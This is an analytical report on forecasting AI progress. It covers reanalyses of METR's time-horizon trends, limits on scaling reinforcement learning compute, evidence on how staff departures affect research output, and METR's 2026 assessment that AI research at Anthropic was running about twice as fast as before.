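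*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's results fit several different growth curves. It also finds that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't allow for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Correcting this moves forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it shifts the whole trend but barely changes its slope. The analysis treats the human task times as exact, however, which its author warned "could be a big deal".

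*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested this. METR averages the times of the people who completed a task and treats the average as exact. The reanalysis accounted for the uncertainty from failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that no one completed, and carried it through to the time horizons and doubling times.

The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling times changed little because multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope.

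An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people. Skilled people finish sooner, so long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the measured horizons of recent models would be too low. This bias would hide some of the acceleration. If it halved the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 but did not affect that of GPT-4o, the true rise was seven doublings instead of six, or one every 80 days.

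Changing the definition of the horizon has a much larger effect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR tested. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The shape of the curve fitted to each model's results seems to matter less for the trend. A comment on *How to game the METR plot* points out that many other curves also give exponential growth. A forecaster can use either definition, but has to measure the periods before and after the break in the same way.

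### Whether the faster pace can last

Even a real acceleration may be temporary. When laboratories began training reasoning models, reinforcement learning used a small part of their training compute, so they could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. They can't keep doing this once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget.

Suppose a laboratory uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning and increases that amount a hundredfold a year, while its total training compute grows fivefold a year. After about 18 months, reinforcement learning would use all of the training compute, and from then on it could grow only fivefold a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning would then fall by about two-thirds, since it would be proportional to ln 5 (about 1.6)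 instead of ln 100 (about 4.6). In practice, laboratories would slow this growth sooner because they also need compute for pretraining.

On this view, the 2024 break was a level shift spread over a few years. If progress runs at twice its old rate for two years and then returns to the old rate, the frontier stays two years ahead of the old trend. Forecasts that treat the faster pace as permanent can then be badly wrong. For example, a milestone 30 ECI points away takes two years at 15 points a year, but three years and nine months if the pace drops back to 8 points a year.

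Growth in the ECI has not clearly returned to its old rate. The index rose from 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 13 points a year. According to Newsroom America, METR found in its November 2026 update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

But this doesn't refute the argument, because the contribution of reinforcement learning may have started to shrink just as another source of progress took over. Anthropic's internal models began to improve faster in October 2025, while AI systems were doing a growing share of the company's research. The overall trend would look much the same if reinforcement learning were still producing most of the gains.

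The low starting point is a good reason to expect smaller gains from scaling reinforcement learning alone, but a weaker reason to expect the whole trend to slow, because the trend continued through earlier changes of method. Figures for how laboratories divide their training compute would help show how much the trend depends on scaling reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning already takes up most of the budget and the ECI is still rising by 13 to 15 points a year, something else must be sustaining that pace. If its share is still small, the faster pace has not yet been tested by a slowdown in reinforcement learning scaling.

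## What happens to progress when research staff or organisations change

A change of staff usually affects one laboratory at first, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable problems spread to every major laboratory within about a year and so could change the trend of the whole field. The effect of a staff change is also hard to isolate, because people often leave organisations that are already in trouble and managers tend to reorganise after a disappointment. A laboratory that slows down after losing researchers might have slowed down anyway. The best evidence comes from other sciences, where economists have found cases of people leaving for reasons unrelated to how their research was going.

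### Deaths and dismissals

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied how a scientist's death affects their co-authors. From about 10,000 eminent life scientists, they picked 112 who had died suddenly while still active in research, and followed 5,267 medical-school faculty members who had written papers with them. They matched almost all of these co-authors with similar researchers whose own eminent co-authors were still alive, then compared how the two groups' output changed.

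The co-authors' output, counted as papers weighted by how often researchers cite the journal, fell by 8.2% relative to the matched group. The fall became statistically significant only three to four years after the star's death, and output did not recover. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the delay arose because the co-authors still had the star's last ideas to work through and grants with years left to run. On average, more than nine years had passed since the last joint paper, so most co-authors had not simply lost someone to share the work. The fall was larger for those who worked on topics similar to the star's, but no larger for those whose star had recently sat on grant committees. This suggests that they had lost ideas more than influence.

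*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the narrow subfields of 452 leading scientists who died, some after long illnesses, with similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, so the total rose by about 5%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. By the fifth year, the outsiders' extra papers fully made up for the missing ones. Many of the outsiders' extra papers became highly cited, and most did not build on the star's work.

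A second kind of evidence comes from the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, which happened whether or not their departments were doing well. Waldinger first used these dismissals in *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), with data on the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at every German university from 1925 to 1938. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with wartime bombing, which destroyed buildings and equipment. A 10% loss of human capital caused a lasting drop in output of 0.2 standard deviations, while a 10% loss of physical capital caused a temporary drop of 0.05 standard deviations.

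Research in the 1930s needed far less equipment than AI research does, so the fourfold difference may not hold between losing researchers and losing chips. The difference in how long the damage lasted may apply better to AI, because a laboratory that loses chips can buy more.

After a loss of staff, a capability trend would be more likely to flatten gradually than to drop at once, and the slowdown would be small unless many people left. Suppose a laboratory loses a leading researcher and everyone else becomes 8% less productive. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 7 ECI points a year at the frontier, so progress would at first slow by about 0.6 points a year. If the laboratory released six models a year, with scores scattered around the trend by 1.5 points, an analyst who knew the old trend exactly would need nearly four years of releases before the estimated slowdown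 was twice its standard error.

The effect of a departure could appear sooner in AI capability than in life sciences publications, because capability and publication counts are different measures and AI laboratories release models every few months. Even so, the first models released after a departure rely heavily on work by the people who left.

The result about outsiders may not apply to frontier AI. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin advise against applying it to fields where a few very large teams depend on specialised equipment, such as particle physics, and frontier AI is closer to particle physics in this respect. An outsider with a good idea can write a biology paper, but needs a great deal of compute to train a record-setting model.

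### Measuring the effect at an AI laboratory

The simplest design for a single laboratory is an interrupted time series. The analyst fits the break equation to that laboratory's models alone, with the break date set to the date of the staff change. The jump and the change in slope are the estimated effect. This assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued and that nothing else changed at about the same time. The second assumption fails for the autumn of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, so almost any laboratory that reorganised then would seem to have benefited from it.

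Difference-in-differences, the design that Azoulay and colleagues used, removes changes that affect everyone:

effect = (laboratory after − laboratory before) − (others after − others before)

Comparing a laboratory that has a staff change with others assumes that they would all have improved by the same amount without the change. It also assumes that the change doesn't affect the others, which is rarely true in AI. If a team's departure lowers its old laboratory's score by 2 points and raises its new employer's by 2 points, comparing the two laboratories gives an effect of 4 points. Azoulay and colleagues had a similar concern because co-authors of elite scientists made up 65% of their labour market, so they checked their results after excluding people who were close together in the network. In AI, there are only a few frontier laboratories and they all hire from one another, so such an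 exclusion may leave nobody to compare.

Synthetic control replaces the simple average of other laboratories with a weighted mixture that matches the laboratory's scores before the change. Suppose a laboratory scored 122 and then 130, while rival A scored 120 and 127 and rival B scored 126 and 136. A mixture of two-thirds A and one-third B matches both earlier scores. If A then reaches 135 and B reaches 147, the mixture scores 139, so a score of 136 for the laboratory implies that the change lowered its score by 3 points.

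The method needs a long record before the change, because a mixture of rivals can easily match two earlier scores by luck. It also assumes that the same mixture would have kept matching the organisation's scores without the reorganisation. To test the result, the analyst repeats the analysis on each rival as if it had reorganised, and checks whether the real case shows an unusually large effect. With nine rivals, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, because the real case is one of only ten.

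*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes every frontier organisation as in continuous flux, because its most important technical people seldom stay long. The period before a change being studied will usually include other departures and arrivals, so it is hard to find a long period without such changes to use as a baseline.

Having few models also makes it hard to detect a change in a laboratory's rate of progress. If a laboratory releases three evenly spaced models in the year before a reorganisation and three in the year after, with a scatter of 1.5 points around the trend, the difference between the two slopes has a standard error of 3 points a year. The rate then has to change by about 6 points a year to be significant at the 5% level, provided the analyst already knows the scatter. If the analyst has to estimate the scatter from the same six models, the threshold rises to about 13 points a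 year, and a laboratory that had been keeping pace with the frontier would have to stop improving altogether to reach it. Subtracting a comparison laboratory with equally few models raises the 6-point threshold to about 8.

### The closest studies of AI developers

No published study appears to have used these designs to compare the capability of a laboratory's models before and after a change of staff. The closest studies cover either staff changes or model capabilities, but not both.

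*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses job histories from 2010 to 2022 to map AI workers' moves between listed firms. It identifies firms whose position in the network suddenly improved, usually because they had begun to attract people from other well-connected firms, and matches each with a similar firm that had no such jump. Over the following years, those firms' enterprise value, a measure of what investors think a company is worth, rose by about 10% relative to the matched firms (p = 0.036).

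AI employment also rose at these firms, as did research spending among those that reported it, so where the staff came from may not have caused the gain. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that better business prospects could attract staff and investors at the same time. An investor's valuation is also a poor measure of how good a firm's models are.

The capabilities are in Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models. It splits each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, into parts:

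ln[score/(1 − score)] = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures one company's fixed advantage over others, and the model term captures whatever remains. Developer differences accounted for about 14% of the variation across all the models. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute, which would mean that staff can account for much less than under the roughly even split that Ho and colleagues found. But the Mertens frontier comparison starts from Llama 2 70B, although the much stronger GPT-4 was already out, and ends with GPT-4.5. It therefore spans a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute, which makes compute look especially important.

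For staff changes, the variation within a company matters more. After allowing for compute and release period, models at the 90th percentile of a company's range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. In the equation, that gap is equivalent to raising a score from 50% to 78%. Much of this spread probably comes from small or specialised models, but it shows that two successive models from an unchanged team could easily differ.

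A new research team would change the developer term, but Mertens and colleagues had too few models to test whether that term changes over time. Any such change is included in the model term, along with everything else that term captures.

### Meta between Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Llama 4 disappointed people when Meta released it in April 2025. That summer, Meta moved its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, and spent heavily to recruit researchers from competitors. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026.

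Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the released Llama 4 models, has an ECI score of 134 when run at reduced numerical precision, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick (FP8)*. Muse Spark scored 154, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index*. The two scores come from different editions of the index, so revisions to it could account for a point or two of the 20-point gain. The table compares them with OpenAI's best scores in the same months.

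| Laboratory | April 2025 | April 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 134 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 154 (Muse Spark) | 20 |
| OpenAI | 146.8 (o3) | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 12 |

A difference-in-differences estimate from these four scores is 8 points in Meta's favour. Meta also improved a lot on a second index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. VentureBeat reports a score of 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports 52 for the new model, behind only three others. The two indices use different units, so this 34-point gain can't be compared with the 20 points on the ECI.

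Meta clearly caught up, but its method changed along with its staff. Muse Spark reasons at length, whereas Llama 4 Maverick did not. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, released in the same month, differ in the same way, and o3 scored 9.4 points higher. Adopting long reasoning, which Meta's rivals already used, could therefore account for all 8 points, and the old team might have adopted it too.

Meta also said, according to Fortune (2026), that it had rebuilt its architecture, optimisation and data in nine months and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a tenfold saving corresponds to about 9 ECI points. Their central estimate for the field is a sixfold saving each year, so Meta's claimed improvement over the year between the two models is only moderately better than normal. The claim is about efficiency and doesn't include how much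 compute Meta used for Muse Spark, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the other 11 points came from more compute and how much from better methods.

Llama 4 was also an unfair baseline, because a more typical model often follows an unusually weak one. Companies tend to reorganise after weak models, so reorganisations will tend to look successful even when they have no effect.

The new researchers may still have been essential, either by bringing the methods with them or by persuading Meta to use them sooner. But the scores fit that explanation no better than one in which Meta mainly needed to copy its rivals and spend more.

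### Google's merger and its departures

In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Gemini 1.5 Pro set an ECI record of 132.3 in May 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro set another in November 2025. There is no sound baseline for these results because scores from before 2023, including that of DeepMind's Gopher, are too uncertain to show how fast Google's models were improving before the merger.

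The merger also came five months after ChatGPT's release, when Google had strong reasons to put more people and chips into a competing model whether or not it reorganised. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former DeepMind engineer says that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 "were asked to build products for Google". The researchers' goals therefore changed around the same time as the merger, and the later scores reflect both changes.

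More recently, Google has been losing people. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic. In August, chief scientist Jeff Dean and three senior colleagues left to found a startup, and on the same day DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control. Nolan also reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. DeepMind's ratio of researchers and engineers hired to those who left fell from about twelve to one in the spring of 2023 to two to one by the summer of 2026.

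These departures should be easier to study than the merger, because there are many reliable scores from before them. But it is too early to measure their effect, since models take months to train. It would also be hard to separate the effect of the leadership change from that of losing staff. The fame of the people who left may be a poor guide to what Gemini lost. Jumper's best-known work, for example, was on proteins, which the ECI does not test.

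### OpenAI and the companies its staff founded

The group that founded Anthropic left OpenAI around the end of 2020, after GPT-3 came out and more than two years before GPT-4. GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. That increase was worth about 17 ECI points by Ho and colleagues' central estimate, or 12 to 20 across the three model families they examined. Given that uncertainty, a loss of 2 or 3 points from missing researchers would be undetectable. OpenAI went on setting records, so the departure was not crippling, but it might have progressed faster with those people.

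By June 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, slightly above the 128 for OpenAI's GPT-4o from the month before. The founders' knowledge surely helped, as did the billions they raised for compute and the people they hired afterwards. Zeki Data estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year since 2022, compared with 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind.

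Staff also move to organisations that are already succeeding. Fortune (2025) suggested that Claude's popularity with developers might have influenced engineers who moved to Anthropic. If so, better models led to hiring, as well as hiring leading to better models. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, instead criticised OpenAI for putting products ahead of safety. A move made for that reason is closer to a natural experiment because it isn't a response to model performance, but the effect of one person's move is far too small to detect in a handful of model scores.

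A team that leaves to found a company may not stay together. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines with several ex-colleagues. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that four co-founders had left within a year, including Lilian Weng, who was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) cited pay as a reason, since new laboratories struggle to match the cash that larger companies offer. Any estimate of OpenAI's permanent losses from Murati's departure would have to exclude the people who came back.

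A laboratory's internal records, such as the headcount data METR obtained from Anthropic, would help more here than another benchmark. Monthly figures for staff and compute would at least show which changed first.

### Why breaks at single laboratories cancel out

Llama 4 Maverick was 13 points behind o3, but Meta's bad year does not appear in the frontier series because the series includes only record-setting models and Llama 4 set no record.

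Losing one laboratory has little effect on the frontier, even when the laboratories are evenly matched. Suppose five laboratories follow the same trend, and each one's best model lies above or below it at random with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of the five models is 3.5 points above the trend. If one laboratory shuts down, the best of the remaining four is on average 3.1 points above it. If the trend rises 13 points a year, that 0.4-point difference is less than two weeks of progress.

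Researchers who leave a laboratory usually keep working. Nolan reports that, of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% joined another frontier developer. They took their knowledge with them, while DeepMind kept its code, its data and whatever their former colleagues had learned. Two laboratories can then use a method that only one used before. If the new employer was behind, the field may gain from the move.

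Ideas also spread without anyone changing jobs, through papers, openly released models and products that competitors can study. Mertens and colleagues estimate that improvements shared across developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the year to September 2023 and the nine months to March 2025. Secrecy slows the spread of ideas. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and if other laboratories do the same, it will take longer for the rest to catch up with a laboratory that pulls ahead or take over from one that suffers a setback.

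Some losses still delay progress at the frontier. If the leading laboratory is 5 points ahead when it stops improving, and the others keep gaining the same 13 points a year, the frontier stands still for nearly five months. Some people also stop trying to build better language models altogether. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, and Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which *Pathways to AGI* presents as perhaps the most significant attempt so far to bring a different approach to the frontier. Moves like these take people away from the methods behind the current trend, at least until the new approaches produce competitive models.

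The calculation with five laboratories also assumed that their good and bad years were independent. A chip shortage would slow all five at once, and a research tool that they all adopted in the same year would speed them all up. In either case, no laboratory would stay on the old trend to offset the change, so the break would appear in the frontier series at close to its full size.

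## AI systems as research labour, and the acceleration measured at Anthropic

AI systems that do research could speed up every frontier laboratory at once, and Anthropic has begun to measure how much of its own research AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which grades work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Claude reached that level on under 1% of the work in February 2026 and on 26% in August. By then, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were running at once on the company's busiest internal platform. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

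This is a change in who does the research, but the index alone doesn't show whether research got faster. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks and people spend the time they save on checking its work, the models won't improve any sooner. Anthropic also acknowledges a risk in using AI systems to rate work that AI systems did.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for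 free, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic showed METR its benchmark scores for unreleased models, its headcount, figures on staff use of AI, and the compute used for each area of training. METR also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models. METR could use the scores to check whether progress had sped up, and the staff and compute records to test some of the explanations.

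METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on its internal index, the AECI, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all its evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

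Bot Mutiny reports that when METR made other reasonable choices about the data and the fit, its estimates of the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

The result surprised many of the people who produced it. METR had expected diminishing returns and dependence on compute to hold back progress unless some other input grew remarkably fast. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Members of the METR team still disagreed with one another after seeing the data.

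Outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose where they depended on the removed evidence, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

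Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible reason to hide the causes of the acceleration, but a forecaster would need to know those causes to judge how long it will last.

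### How the estimate rose during 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but said the report did not adequately support it.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers about how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more important criticism was that the argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate the research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's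 internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic then published figures that seemed much more dramatic. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company warned that the code figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

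The August risk report was more cautious. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises it as saying that research is significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that version's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. The private report also said the true figure could plausibly be above 2x.

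METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but a reader of the public report could easily have imagined 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

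In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that on her reading of Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

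Anthropic's published estimates rose too. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy.

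The rising figures don't prove that the acceleration was getting stronger. Both 1.5 and 1.7 lie within METR's interval, so the differences could come from noise. Several of the numbers also measure different things:

| What increased | By how much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code per engineer | 8 times | 2021–2024 |
| Output, as staff judged it in March | about 4 times | The same staff without AI |
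| Research speed, in the private August report | just under 2 times | The same research without AI |
| AECI growth, in the Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 times | Anthropic's earlier growth |
| AECI growth, as METR estimated it | 1.9 times | Growth before October 2025 |

Only the last two are slope ratios. By Ho and colleagues' central estimates, doubling the speed at which methods improve gives a slope ratio of 1.5, so an AECI slope ratio of 1.9 is a stronger claim than a doubling of research speed.

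### A jump at Mythos, or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance on Anthropic's earlier models. Mowshowitz concedes that, based only on the released models, one could argue that the trend jumped at Mythos and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

The three models that matter most here extend the series well past Mythos. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in its dealings with METR, and finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

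The table below shows how far ahead of the old trend Anthropic would be in three simplified scenarios, measured in months of progress at the old rate. In the first, the rate rises to 1.9 times its old value in October 2025. In the second, the rate never changes, but the trend jumps by seven months' worth of progress in April 2026, around the time of Mythos. In the third, the rate rises to 1.6 times its old value in October, and the trend jumps by three months' worth of progress in April.

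| Date | Rate of 1.9, no jump | Seven-month jump only | Rate of 1.6 and three-month jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 2.7 | 0 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | 5.4 | 7 | 6.6 |
| July 2026 | 8.1 | 7 | 8.4 |
| October 2026 | 10.8 | 7 | 10.2 |

A pure jump is hard to tell from a steeper slope in July, but by October their predictions are almost four months apart, so the autumn models could considerably weaken the case for a pure jump. They can't provide similar evidence against the mixed version, because its prediction ends less than a month from the steeper slope's. The public frontier gains about one ECI point a month, and the error on a single model's score is often larger than that.

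The evidence favours a real change in slope, but its size depends on how much of the gain the analyst assigns to Mythos. Under the first version, the following year would bring as much progress as 1.9 years at the old rate, compared with 1.6 years under the mixed version. Forecasters who accept METR's data could reasonably use either version.

If Mythos was much larger than the models before it, its size would easily explain a jump, and part of the year's gain would come from that one-off increase rather than from faster research. METR's finding on compute is evidence against a large effect of this kind, but doesn't rule one out. Compute can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in steps, and a big step just after the start of the new regime would make the fitted slope steeper.

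Unreleased models can also distort the trend if they are dated differently from earlier ones. Suppose an analyst dates the earlier models by their release, but the newest by the end of its training, three months before it could have been released. A year of progress would then appear to have taken nine months, which raises the estimated rate by a third. Internal scores help to settle the dispute over Mythos only if the analyst dates all the models in the same way.

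### A slow baseline and easily checked tasks

Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been abnormally slow, which METR lists among the ways it might have overestimated the acceleration. If the company's normal growth rate was 36% higher than the one in the data, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.4.

METR got the same figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the wider comparison would be misleading because the same score would mean less for a competitor's model.

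The baseline begins in March 2024, so it covers the period when reasoning models sped up progress across the field. If Anthropic kept up with the field in those months, its new pace is a second acceleration. If it fell behind and later caught up, some of the 1.9 comes from catching up, which can't continue once a company has reached the front.

The AECI's tasks pose a different kind of problem because their answers are easy to verify, and both reinforcement learning and AI research assistants work best on such tasks. Anthropic could therefore be improving much faster at what the index measures than at everything else. METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason, and was less sure what the acceleration meant for broader and vaguer work.

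It also saw a possible error in the other direction, because the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effect. Company revenue is one rough measure of that effect. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier companies (leaving out Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Growth in the total sped up mainly because Anthropic came to make up more of it, so these figures don't show a break at Anthropic.

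TasteVal, the benchmark of experiment design, provides better outside support. Its data come from released models and do not depend on Anthropic's index. It shows a break in December 2025, close to the October date at Anthropic. However, TasteVal's scoring is also automatic, so it can't show whether models have improved as fast at research that is hard to judge.

### Why extra training compute is an unlikely cause

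METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It had seen Anthropic's own compute figures rather than estimating them from chip purchases or prices. Compute could have steepened the trend only if Anthropic had increased it by a larger factor each year than before.

Ho and colleagues' formula gives an idea of how much larger. With their central estimates and fivefold growth in compute, capability rises by 0.57 units a year, of which 0.27 come from compute. A slope ratio of 1.9 raises the total to 1.08. If methods still supply only 0.30, compute has to supply 0.78, so Anthropic would have needed to multiply its training compute by exp(0.78/0.168), or a little over 100, in a year. Even a slope ratio of 1.3 would have required fourteenfold growth. An increase of that size would be hard to miss in a company's records, so METR's confidence is reasonable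 even though outsiders can't see the figures.

By the same arithmetic, the other explanation requires extraordinary gains from methods. If compute kept growing fivefold, methods had to supply 0.81 units, 2.7 times as much as before. The compute needed to reach a given capability would then have fallen about 120-fold over the year, compared with the sixfold fall that Ho and colleagues estimated for the field. With the highest of their three estimates of k, the fall is still about 50-fold. Both figures are far beyond the tenfold saving that Meta claimed for Muse Spark.

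One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning has changed k, so that each increase in compute now adds more capability than it did for the models in Ho and colleagues' data. Another is that recent models use more compute while answering, which the formula counts as better methods. Anthropic may also have improved unusually fast on the particular tasks in its index. Under any of these explanations, the measured acceleration would stand, but less of it would come from general improvements in research.

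Training is also only one use of compute. A laboratory with many more researchers, or many more chips for experiments, could find better methods sooner without any help from AI. Anthropic's staff has grown quickly for years, but hiring would have had to speed up to steepen the trend permanently.

### How METR arrived at a share of 80%

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It describes this figure as very uncertain, and reached it by judgement rather than from a single calculation. Faster growth in training compute had been ruled out as a cause, and interviews and surveys suggested that AI was roughly doubling the pace at which Anthropic improved its models. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since.

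If AI supplies 80% of the acceleration, it supplies a smaller share of total progress. If the rate of progress doubles from 1 to 2, the acceleration is 1, and AI supplies 0.8 of that. Without AI the rate would be 1.2, so AI makes progress 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. The next table repeats this calculation for METR's range of overall rates, and also for a smaller AI share.

| Current rate relative to the old one | Speed-up from AI if its share is 50% | Speed-up from AI if its share is 80% |
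|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 times | 1.50 | 2.14 |

These figures use the old rate as the baseline for research without AI. Anthropic's staff already used AI before October 2025, so the true speed-up over working without AI would be somewhat higher.

Staff estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model in October said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. This was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain does not produce an equal gain for the company.

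Part of the reason is that the work AI doesn't speed up limits the gain for the whole project. If AI makes 55% of a project go 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the project finishes only about twice as fast. The rest might be waiting for an experiment to run or deciding what to try next. Duplicated work also lowers the gain in the production function. With λ = 0.4, a twelvefold rise in productivity makes methods improve 2.7 times as fast, which is what the AECI slope seemed to require. The polls and the benchmark scores may therefore be consistent, but many other values would fit just as well.

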